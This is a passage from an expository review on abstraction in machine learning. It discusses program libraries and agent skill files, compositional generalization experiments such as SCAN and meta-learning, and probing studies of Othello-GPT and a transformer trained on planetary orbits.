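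Sesterhenn and colleagues found the same with TroVE. Its developers had reported a score of 12% without the library, but this rose to 24% when the model could make as many attempts as TroVE. TroVE scored 25% after Sesterhenn's team corrected an error in how it chose between answers. The remaining difference was not statistically significant.

### Why DreamCoder's functions were more useful

DreamCoder worked under different conditions, which may explain why its results seem to contradict these findings. It started with very few functions and trained on tasks that had a lot in common. It also added a function only after finding a use for it in existing solutions, whereas LEGO-Prover and TroVE added lemmas and functions in case later problems needed them.

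The language models also already knew Python and its standard libraries. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tentatively suggest that the mathematics questions were too diverse for a new library to help, and that the standard libraries already covered whatever the questions had in common. Naming a function saves very little if the model can write it in one line. The low counts don't show that language models lack reusable abstractions, because a model may have them in its weights and not need to store them again in a file.

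Even a compressed library may not suit future problems, because DreamCoder's objective counts only the programs it has already written. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025), which introduces a method for compressing code into shared libraries, acknowledges that compression may not correlate with reuse.

### Skill files for current agents

In October 2025, Anthropic introduced a standard format for giving agents instructions that they can consult as needed. Each *skill* is a folder containing a text file called SKILL.md, sometimes along with scripts or reference material. The agent sees a one-line description of each skill and opens the full file if it looks relevant. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, traces these files back to stored code such as Voyager's. Most of these files now contain prose. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted roughly two million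 published skills. About 60% of the ones they were able to download consisted of a single file.

SkillsBench has 87 tasks in fields such as finance, science and cybersecurity. Each task comes with skills that people wrote or selected, and an automatic test checks the result. The researchers ran 18 combinations of model and *harness*, the software around the model, with and without the skills. All 18 did better with the skills, and the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%.

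In one task, the agent had to use river data to identify places at risk of flooding. Without a skill, agents succeeded only 1.9% of the time because they made up their own statistical methods. A skill that named the standard method used by US government hydrologists and gave the exact function calls raised the success rate to 68.5%. Gains were smallest in mathematics and software engineering, where models have more training.

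The average gain is probably higher than users should expect, because the organisers chose well-written skills and rejected tasks where skills made no measurable difference. Even so, success rates fell on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because a skill prescribed a complicated method when a simpler one would have worked.

Yang (2026), in *Signal or Noise?*, got a much less favourable result with 31 public skills for web development. Across four models and 1,000 tasks, adding a skill to the prompt lowered the rate of success within two attempts by 1.3% to 4.2%, and increased the amount of text processed by at least 72%. Yang also tried irrelevant skills of the same length. For some models, these did nearly as much harm as the relevant ones, so the extra text was distracting them. For others, length made no difference, but the content of the relevant skills misled them.

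These results are compatible. Yang put the skills directly into the prompt, so agents couldn't ignore them, and models already do web development well. *Beyond Gain* (2026) cites another test of 49 public skills for software engineering, in which 39 brought no improvement. For 24 of those, the agent already passed every task without the skill, and for the other 15 it did equally badly either way. A skill helps most when the agent can carry out a procedure but doesn't already know it.

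### Can agents write their own skills?

Li and colleagues also asked agents to write skills for a task without solving it. A fresh agent then attempted the task with those skills.

| Harness and model | No skills | Skills written by the agent | Skills from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

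This is weaker evidence than it first appears against the idea that models can turn experience into reusable knowledge, because the agents were told not to solve the task and so had no experience to draw on. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that the researchers examined, the second agent also never looked at the skills. An unread file can't lower an agent's performance, so something else must explain part of the drop in those two rows. With Claude Code, writing the skills sometimes used up effort that should have gone into the task.

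Some of the skills were wrong. In one, the agent wrote as fact that a 3D scan was in millimetres, which put the answer off by a factor of about a thousand, though the test's maintainers later accepted that interpretation too. The clearest success was also a poor example of abstraction. The agent had listed the exact components to fix and the labels that the automatic test would check, so the skill contained the answers to a single task.

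Later evidence shows that generated skills can work well. With the method in *SkillAlchemy* (2026), agents solved an average of 55.8% of SkillsBench tasks across four combinations of model and harness, 1.5 points more than with skills supplied by people. On media tasks, the generated skills described the overall procedure well but were more likely to omit the precise settings needed at difficult steps. An abstract description can therefore be worse than a longer one if it leaves out too much.

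Having a stronger model rewrite a skill doesn't reliably improve it, either. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6.1-Sol repeatedly revised skills without feedback on whether the changes helped. After 30 rounds, agents scored 6.0 points lower on average with the revised skills than with the originals, and swapping skills between the two models didn't remove the loss. DreamCoder and Voyager, by contrast, tested each program before storing it.

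### Telling reuse from storage

A large library shows only that an agent has stored things. Retrieval is slightly better evidence that the stored material is useful, but it can also mislead. *LAGO* (2026) reports that 79% to 86% of the options its language agents used came from storage, and warns that this measures retrieval, not whether the content helped. In *FinSkillBench* (2026), a test of agents on investment tasks, agents loaded the skills they had written in 97.7% of runs (excluding one model), but the skills rarely made their answers more accurate.

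To show reuse, researchers need to find a function or procedure that contributes to solving at least two problems other than the one it came from. They can look for exact copies, as Berlot-Attwell and colleagues did, and then for adapted ones. To show that reuse helps, they also need to compare the library with an equally long but irrelevant one, and with an agent that uses the same total computation on extra attempts. That total should include the computation used to build the library. DreamCoder's test against stored whole solutions also separates the benefit of finding common parts from the benefit of having more memory.

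Few tests of skill files meet all these conditions. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that most evidence comes from agents that start with no memory and receive the right skill for the task, whereas real agents must choose from whatever is installed. It proposes comparing agents given no skill, a hand-picked skill, or a library to choose from.

Choosing a skill is difficult even with a small library. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested agents with 1, 10, 20 and 30 installed skills, only one of which was relevant. Most of the decline in performance came between 1 and 10, mainly because agents didn't open any skill; they seldom opened the wrong one. The problem with macros was different, since every addition made the search longer, but the result is similar, because an agent doesn't benefit from a good skill if it doesn't recognise when to apply it.

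Better models seem to keep smaller and more useful libraries. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex stored fewer skills than the older GPT-4o and used them more often, while GPT-4o accumulated task-specific skills. Better models may also need less help from a library. When agents worked on research problems in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), gpt-oss-120b retrieved between six and seven skills per prompt, while the stronger gpt-6-sol retrieved about one for every two prompts. The weaker model also gained more from improvements to the library.

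How a model uses a skill may matter more than how often. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) traced each line of the agents' robot programs to its source. Kimi K3 relied most heavily on general skills that the human programmer hadn't used, but it wrote little new code and improved by only 7 points. The stronger models used the skills they needed from the library and wrote new code where the existing skills were inadequate.

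A growing library is therefore most likely to improve performance when tasks share a procedure that the agent lacks, someone has checked that the stored version works, and the agent can identify where it applies. The library must also be used often enough to justify the work of building it. DreamCoder met these conditions in its small, well-chosen domains. Language models already contain so much knowledge that the best candidates for their libraries are specialised procedures such as the flood calculation, and so far people have supplied most of them.

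## Recombining known parts: the SCAN experiments and their successors

Once DreamCoder had learned *filter*, it could use the function anywhere, because its programming language already had rules for putting one function inside another. Without such rules, a stored part works only in the combinations that the learner has practised. Neural networks don't start with such rules, and researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether networks can learn to combine the parts they know. This question matters for the abstraction view because a description must apply beyond the cases it came from to count as an abstraction.

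### The argument from systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that any native speaker of English who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who has memorised a phrase book, however, might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn called the native speaker's ability *systematic*, and argued that thought is systematic too.

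Their explanation is that thoughts have parts. A mind that represents the thought that John loves the girl as LOVES(John, the girl) has everything it needs to build LOVES(the girl, John). A neural network may instead represent each thought as one pattern of activity, no part of which stands for John. It could then be able to think one thought but not the other, so the theory that minds are networks doesn't explain why people never have such gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn kept this argument separate from the one about *productivity*, the ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences, because their opponents could deny that people have that ability.

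The argument is about explanation, so correct behaviour alone can't answer it. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language with only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker could get everything right by using a list of the four, but the list wouldn't explain why everybody who knows one of them knows all four. Goodale and Mascarenhas grant that someone could design a symbolic system with gaps, for example by adding a rule that only a may come first, so symbols make systematicity the simplest case but don't guarantee it.

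A network might also explain systematicity by implementing a system of symbols. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma, because such a network would no longer be an alternative to Fodor and Pylyshyn's theory. The dilemma matters less to the question of what intelligence is, since a network that implemented rules for combining parts would still have those rules.

### Jumping twice

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned the argument into an experiment. Their data set, SCAN, consists of commands in simplified English, which a network has to translate into sequences of actions. The command "jump around left after jump twice", for example, has two halves:

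- "jump twice" means JUMP JUMP.
- "jump around left" means turning left and jumping, four times over: LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP.

"After" means that the second half comes first, so the full answer is JUMP JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP.

SCAN has only 13 words. The verbs "walk", "look", "run" and "jump" can stand alone. These four and "turn" can also go left or right in three ways, as in "jump left", "jump opposite left" and "jump around left". That makes 4 + 5 × 2 × 3 = 34 phrases. Each can occur once, "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102 simple commands, and "and" or "after" can join any two of these. The total is

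102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910

A learner who understands the 13 words and how they combine can carry out all 20,910 commands, while a phrase book would need an entry for each.

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, then the standard kind for translation, on some of the commands and tested them on others. The table gives the best result in each test:

| Test commands | Correct |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
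| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on those that need up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on "turn left" only by itself | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" only by itself | 1.2% |

The random test is easier than it looks. A network trained on only 4% of the commands got about 93% of the rest right. But even with 2% of the commands used for training, every simple command in the test had also appeared in training, about eight times on average, so the network mostly had to combine two simple commands it had already seen.

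"Turn left" was much easier than "jump" because the action LTURN also appeared in the training answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", whereas JUMP appeared only in the answer to "jump". Even so, one network translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left", the sort of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn said people don't have.

The 1.2% result for "jump" is less damning than it looks, because nothing in training showed that "jump" is the same kind of word as "walk". *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalization. Lake and Baroni had anticipated part of this objection by adding some of the 7,706 combinations with "jump" to the training set. With 8 of them, the network got 38.3% of the others right, with 16 it got 77.8%, and with 32 it got 88.4%, so it was doing far more than memorising.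 But a learner who understood "twice" and "around" should have needed only a hint that "jump" is a verb.

One response, described in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019), was to build a network that processes a word's role in the sentence separately from its meaning. This design substantially improved results on SCAN.

### Training a network to compose

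Six years after SCAN, Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, kept the network standard and changed the training. They first tested 25 people on a small invented language in which instructions stand for rows of coloured circles. "Dax" means red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. Three other words are functions:

- "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" is red red red.
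- "Blicket" puts the first colour on both sides of the second, so "wif blicket dax" is green red green.
- "Kiki" swaps whatever stands before it with whatever stands after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue red.

To interpret "wif blicket dax kiki lug", a participant has to work out the part before "kiki", which is green red green, and then put blue in front of it. After studying 14 examples, people answered 80.7% of new instructions correctly. In about a quarter of their errors, they translated each word into one circle, as if none of the words were functions.

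The network was a transformer with about 1.4 million parameters. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 small languages, each with its own randomly generated rules. For each language, the network received some examples and a new instruction in a single input, and had to produce the answer. Memorising what "dax" means was useless because the meaning changed with every language, so the network had to learn to infer meanings from the examples and combine them. Lake and Baroni call this training method *meta-learning for compositionality*, or MLC. After training, they fixed the network's weights and gave it the language that people had learned.

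When the researchers sampled answers from the network's output probabilities, its error rate was 17.6%, close to the human rate. This is partly because Lake and Baroni had deliberately mixed typical human mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people make them. The best network made no errors when it gave only its most probable answers. A version of MLC had an error rate of 0.22% on SCAN's "jump" test, compared with 99.27% for the same architecture with ordinary training. But the MLC version got all of SCAN's longer action sequences wrong.

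MLC shows that a standard network can learn to use a new word in combinations without built-in symbolic machinery. The main objection is that the researchers trained the network on the same kind of generalization they tested, using languages from the same family, while people did the task without such practice. Lake and Baroni accept that MLC works only when a new language resembles those in training. They suggest that children may also improve at composition through practice, though not with thousands of artificial grammars.

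### How far the practice carries

Goodale and Mascarenhas found that MLC generalizes only within very narrow limits. In training, every function had produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn a new word for repeating a colour two to eight times, although less reliably towards eight. It couldn't learn a word for repeating a colour nine times, or even once, which only requires leaving the colour as it is. When they trained a new network without any functions that produced four circles, it could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, even though it had practised with three and five.

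The researchers also wrote 100 new instructions in the language people had learned. The network got 51 of them right under every assignment of words to colours, and 25 wrong under every assignment. On one instruction, it was correct 62% of the time when green was the colour shown only by itself, but 16% of the time when that colour was yellow.

MLC's failures with new functions lie outside what Lake and Baroni claimed for it, but a later experiment tested it within its training range. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, retrained the network, and it got 95.2% of the standard test instructions right. They point out that 178 of the 200 languages in that test combine types of rule that occurred together in training. They then gave the network examples of two familiar kinds of function, one that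 reverses the order of its two arguments and one that keeps it. The test instructions alternated between these functions three times and did not exceed the length of those in training.

Willkomm and colleagues first asked the network for the inner part of each instruction and the outer step separately, giving it the correct inner result for the outer step. It answered both correctly at least 98.8% of the time. When it had to answer the whole instruction at once, it was right 0% of the time with one arrangement of the functions and 2.6% with the other. In the first arrangement, about 80% of its answers would have been right if the reversing function had occurred all three times.

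This is the best evidence that the network had not learned to combine parts in general, because it rules out unfamiliar parts and unfamiliar lengths as causes of its mistakes. Neither group tested people on the new instructions, so people might make some of the same mistakes. But someone who can solve both parts can write down the result of the first and use it in the second, whereas the network had to answer without notes.

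### More data or more variety

In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) report that standard networks learn to generalise to new combinations just by scaling up data and model size, provided the training data sufficiently cover the range of possible tasks. This condition is important. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the amount and diversity of data separately for image classifiers. Accuracy was 27% to 95% lower on unseen combinations. Adding more images of the same combinations wasn't enough to solve the problem, but greater variety in the training images helped.

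Variety may help because, when there are many combinations, describing their parts takes a shorter description than listing every combination. A network trained only on red cubes and blue spheres can represent each as a single thing without using extra capacity. With 50 colours and 50 shapes, there are 2,500 pairs but only 100 parts, so learning the parts takes far less capacity. A library of functions is worthwhile for the same reason, but here the network has to find the parts without explicit instruction.

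Varied training examples don't help if a network can solve them without combining steps. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), language models trained only on one-step examples solved at most 2.2% of two-step tasks, even with 64 attempts at each. Training on random two-step examples didn't help either, because these often have a shortcut. But after training on just 100 two-step examples without shortcuts, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 17% of the tasks and a 32-billion-parameter model solved 25%.

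Reinforcement learning can help a model combine known parts in patterns it has never practised. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a game where the player combines a few given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. The researchers removed every training problem with the structure A/B + C, along with its four-number extensions, such as A/(B + C) + D. The trained models could still solve these problems. They also solved about 40% of problems with six numbers when given 32 attempts at each.

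### What happens as the steps add up

Early results for language models, such as GPT-4's 58% on Lake and Baroni's invented-word task in 2023, are now mostly of historical interest. Recent tests of multi-step reasoning, such as the rule-combining puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, are much harder.

*Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) combines up to four problems about networks of points and lines into one task. As the number of problems rose from one to four, the average score fell from 58.2% to 38.2% for models that wrote code, and from 33.5% to 21.0% for those that reasoned in words. On *MechReasoner* (2026), a test of reasoning about physical mechanisms, GPT-5.5 scored 60.9% overall, nearly twice the score of the older o3. In each of the six kinds of task, though, GPT-5.5 scored between 19.6 and 75 points lower at the most complex level than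 at the simplest.

A decline like this doesn't by itself show that a model can't compose. A solver that gets each step right 95% of the time and combines the steps perfectly still completes only 81% of four-step problems and 36% of twenty-step ones. In the graph test, if models had an independent 58.2% chance of solving each problem, they would solve all four only 11% of the time, but they did so 38.2% of the time. The comparison is rough, because models and problems differ, but it gives no sign of a special difficulty in joining the parts. To detect such a difficulty, researchers need to test the parts and the whole separately, as Willkomm and colleagues did.

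The decline can also be very small. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to answer questions that require linking two facts. The model correctly answered 90.7% of questions that required linking three facts and 88.0% of those that required five.

### Built in or learned

Some researchers now let ordinary code do much of the combining. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab argue in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) that language models remain unreliable at composition even though they can solve superhuman tasks. Their harness keeps a long text outside the model's prompt. The model writes a program that cuts the text into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh language model call, and combines the answers.

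Zhang and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. Without the harness, the model's scores on short tasks often rose higher, but the improvement carried over poorly to long ones. With the harness, scores on long tasks closely followed those on short ones. Some strategies also carried over to other subjects, such as from finding texts in a similar style to finding similar mathematics problems. The researchers attribute this to each call receiving a familiar kind of input, even when the whole task is new. The same method would probably have let MLC solve the alternating functions, since the network could already solve both parts.

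Composition therefore doesn't have to be built into the network, because varied training can teach it. But trained networks have so far composed reliably only when the new combinations are close to those in training, while a short program with SCAN's rules would get every command right at any length. Where errors would be serious, it makes sense to have the model choose the parts and code combine them, though the model still has to learn to choose well.

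The rules for combining parts are also abstractions. "Twice" means doing an action and then repeating it, whatever the action is, and a network that can walk twice and run twice but not jump twice hasn't fully learned it. The failures on SCAN are thus compatible with the view that intelligence consists in abstraction, if that view covers these general rules as well as the parts. Willkomm and colleagues propose testing directly whether practice is enough to learn the rules, by training a network on a wider range of languages and seeing whether the failure on alternating functions disappears or merely moves to combinations the network still hasn't practised.

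## What trained networks contain: Othello-GPT and the planetary-orbit experiment

A network that has learned what "twice" means can give the same correct answers as one that has learned thousands of separate cases, which is why Krakauer and colleagues asked for evidence of coarse-graining inside the network. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem unusually clearly with two networks that draw the same picture of a skull.

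Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the picture. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked and letting the software vary the networks behind them. The second has the same shape, but it started with random weights and was trained by the standard method to copy the skull, and its copy looks identical.

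Every neuron also has a value at every pixel, so its output can be drawn as an image. In the bred network, the left and right halves of these images match from the early layers on. A neuron can produce this symmetry by computing a bell curve such as exp(−x²), which has the same value at x and −x, so later neurons that use it treat both sides alike. In the trained network, the neurons show irregular patches, and the halves match only in the final picture. Changing one weight in the bred network can change the mouth's height or make the skull wink, while in the trained network it distorts the whole picture.

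Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of representation *fractured*, because it has several disconnected copies of what should be one idea, and *entangled*, because changing one thing disturbs others. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the trained network only had to draw one skull and nothing in its training rewarded reuse, while a Picbreeder network came from many rounds in which people chose among variations of its ancestors. The behavioural evidence from language models is also old. GPT-3, from 2020, correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things in three out of three trials, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals every time. Kumar and colleagues accept that such errors may disappear in larger models, but argue that the underlying fracture could remain.

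### A board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network, Othello-GPT, received each game as a list of squares and learned to predict a legal next move. Its training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for the untrained network. When the researchers removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate was still only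 0.02%, so the network can't simply have memorised games.

To test whether Othello-GPT represents the board internally, the researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that use the network's internal activity to predict whether a given square is black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only weight its inputs and add them up, was wrong at least 20% of the time. A probe with an extra layer was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on an untrained copy of the network.

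A probe can find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore changed the network's internal activity until the probe reported a different state for one square, then let the network finish its prediction. If the network relies on the internal board, it should predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. It averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the change. On boards that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06 errors with the change.

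The linear probes had failed because they used the wrong categories. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) classified discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move, rather than by colour. A black disc is "mine" when black is to move and "yours" when white is, so working out its colour requires combining ownership with whose turn it is, which no weighted sum can do. With "mine", "yours" and "empty" as the categories, linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate. Adding a single vector to the network's activity could then flip a disc as effectively as the earlier, more complicated intervention. As with Korf's Eight Puzzle, one description was more useful than another that contained the same information.

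Later work has mostly strengthened the case for an internal board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the investigation with seven families of language model and found further support. Much of the board might be easy to guess from the list of moves, since a disc that never flips keeps its original colour, so *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probes with a baseline that ignores all flips. The linear "mine/yours" probe closed 92% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score, so the network must also represent the effects of captures.

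### One general rule or many local ones?

The internal board is an abstraction because many different orders of moves lead to the same position. But a network could compute it either with a compact program that starts with the first four discs and applies the same flipping rule after every move, or with a collection of heuristics that has separate rules for separate parts of the board.

There is good evidence that Othello-GPT uses local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron from earlier research that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule applies only to those squares, and it can be wrong because it doesn't check the colours of the discs.

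Singh and colleagues then tried to describe every neuron by a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one later layer. The network stayed accurate when they replaced such neurons with their simple descriptions, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the neurons. They also silenced the neurons that respond when a move is legal in one particular way. The move's probability fell nearly twice as much when it was legal in that way as when it was legal in another. But in about 70% of the cases where silencing the neurons should have mattered, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability, so the network must have other ways to find it.

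Othello-GPT also seems to take shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board. Changing the internal board still changed the predictions in this part of the game, so the network probably uses both the board and the shortcuts.

These findings support Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell's doubt that the internal model is compact. This may be partly due to the network's design rather than a failure to learn the general rule. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board move by move would take one layer per move, up to 60, and Othello-GPT has a fixed eight. It therefore can't run the shortest program, which would update the board this way. The same problem led Finzi and colleagues to set a time limit when measuring description length.

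Checking which moves are legal raises a similar difficulty. A move is legal if a line runs from the empty square through one or more opposing discs to one of the player's own. There are 960 possible lines, counting every starting square, direction and length. A programmer can write the check once and repeat it in a loop, but a network that has to check the whole board at once needs something like a separate copy for each line, so even an excellent one would contain many local rules.

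Othello-GPT's successes don't settle the matter either. Local rules could have handled both the games missing from training and the impossible boards, because both contained the same kinds of line as the training games. A better test, similar to SCAN's "jump" test, would remove from training every game in which a player captures along one particular line, but keep enough games for the network to learn where the squares on that line are. A network with a general rule should still treat the capture as legal, while one with only local rules should not.

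### Testing what a network carries over

Researchers can also study a network without looking inside it, by teaching it something new and seeing how it generalises. Every learner has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to draw some conclusions from limited data rather than others. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) reason in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that a network that has learned a certain description of the world should learn new tasks in terms of that description.

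Their simplest example is a walker on a line of five places, who starts at place 1. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at place 2. After training a network to predict legal steps, the researchers test it as follows:

1. They label each place 0 or 1 at random.
2. They train the network further on 100 sequences, each with the label of the place where it ends.
3. They ask it to label new sequences.
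4. They repeat this with 100 different sets of labels.

If the network describes sequences by where they end, it should give "right" and "right, right, left" the same label every time, even if it has seen only one of them. Sequences that end in different places should often get different labels. The *inductive-bias probe* measures both:

respecting states = P(same prediction | same state)

distinguishing states = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

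Both scores are then scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that always outputs 0 scores 1 for respecting states and 0 for distinguishing them.

All the networks predicted legal steps perfectly, but the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. The LSTM, an older recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. It may have done better because it can update the walker's position one step at a time.

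In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 for respecting boards, about the same as a network with no earlier training, and 0.62 for distinguishing them, worse than that network's 0.84. Much of the confusion was between boards that allow the same next moves. Grouping these boards is also a coarse-graining, and a sensible one for predicting only the next move. But it isn't closed in Rosas and colleagues' sense, because two boards with the same legal moves now may have different ones later.

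Other results in the same paper are more favourable. When the researchers trained the transformers to tell which colour had more discs, the one that had already learned Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one without that training. The Othello-trained transformer also did better on two other questions about the whole board. Learning to predict moves therefore produced something reusable, even if 100 randomly labelled examples were not enough to reveal it.

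### From orbits to forces

Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to many other things. The planetary-orbit experiment tests whether a network can go from predicting orbits to finding the force that explains them.

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a sun and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. They then trained it further to give the force on each planet, which Newton's law makes a simple function of the two masses and the distance. To find out what law the network had learned, they used *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five random samples of solar systems:

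| Source | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Network, sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Network, sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Network, sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Network, sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Network, sample 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't include the distance. The task was feasible, because a method that only looked up the two most similar training examples led to Newton's law in all five samples when it had the true masses, positions and velocities.

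The network plainly didn't apply Newton's law, but the table doesn't establish that it had five different laws of its own. If its force predictions were merely inaccurate, a search for short formulas could easily produce a different odd one for each sample. Vafa and colleagues say only that the network behaves *as if* it had a different law each time.

They also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given a planet's position at 450 times and the force at 10 of those times, and had to predict the remaining forces. The models weren't told that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions were poor. Newton's law is in standard physics textbooks, so the models had probably failed to recognise that it applied here, like the people who had read about the fortress but couldn't solve the tumour problem.

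### Why the network stopped at Kepler

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word, so at the start of training the network treated neighbouring intervals as no more alike than distant ones. It had to learn the layout of space from scratch, and learned it too roughly to compute a force that depends on distance.

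Liu and colleagues gave their transformer ordinary numerical coordinates and added a little noise during training, which kept small errors from growing. It now predicted orbits better, but still didn't settle on Newton's method. That happened only when they limited how many past positions it could see. With a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give the next position from just the last two:

rᵢ₊₁ ≈ 2rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢΔt²

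The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the acceleration aᵢ, which gravity determines, bends it. With only two positions, the network can't fit an ellipse to the past, so it has to estimate the acceleration. The table shows how well linear probes could read the two kinds of quantity from the network, where 1 is perfect:

| Positions the network could see | Shape of the ellipse | Force |
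|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

The network that saw 100 positions also predicted better, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. An ellipse is a good compressed description of an orbit, and it predicts that orbit better than Newton's law does. Newton's law also works for other problems, but training on orbits alone doesn't reward that advantage.

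The result is encouraging, but it doesn't fully answer the original challenge. Every sun in these simulations had the same mass, so the network never had to learn how mass affects the force. Liu's team looked for forces inside the network but didn't test whether it could use them on a new task. They chose to show the network two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws.

### Compression and meaning in everyday concepts

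The ellipse shows that good compression doesn't guarantee a useful abstraction. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) examines the same problem in ordinary concepts such as "bird" and "furniture". The researchers used data from classic psychology experiments in which people judged how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories. They took *embeddings*, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words, from more than 40 language models. They then grouped nearby embeddings into clusters and compared these with the human categories.

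The agreement was about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was much weaker within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but in most models the distance between a word and its category had a correlation below 0.2 with such judgements.

To compare how efficient the groupings are, Shani and colleagues add up two costs:

(bits that the group reveals about the item) + β × (average spread within groups)

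where β sets how much the spread matters. With 16 words in four equal groups, knowing the group supplies 2 of the 4 bits needed to name a word. A single group supplies none, which is the greatest compression, but its spread is large because it lumps everything together. The models' clusters had a lower total cost than the human categories at every number of groups tried. Shani's team concludes that models compress aggressively while people keep extra detail, which helps them reason flexibly.

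The method weakens this conclusion. The formula measures spread using the models' own embeddings, and the clustering procedure minimizes that spread, so the human categories could hardly have scored better. A more informative result is that how efficiently the models compressed, by this measure, had no clear relation to their performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

Abstraction may even require a richer description. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) found in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* that models build features of meaning in their middle layers, where activity varies in more independent ways than elsewhere. The more independent ways a layer's activity varied, the better it predicted people's brain responses to language. A description of what a sentence means can leave out the exact wording but include much that the reader had to infer.

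### Concepts shared between languages

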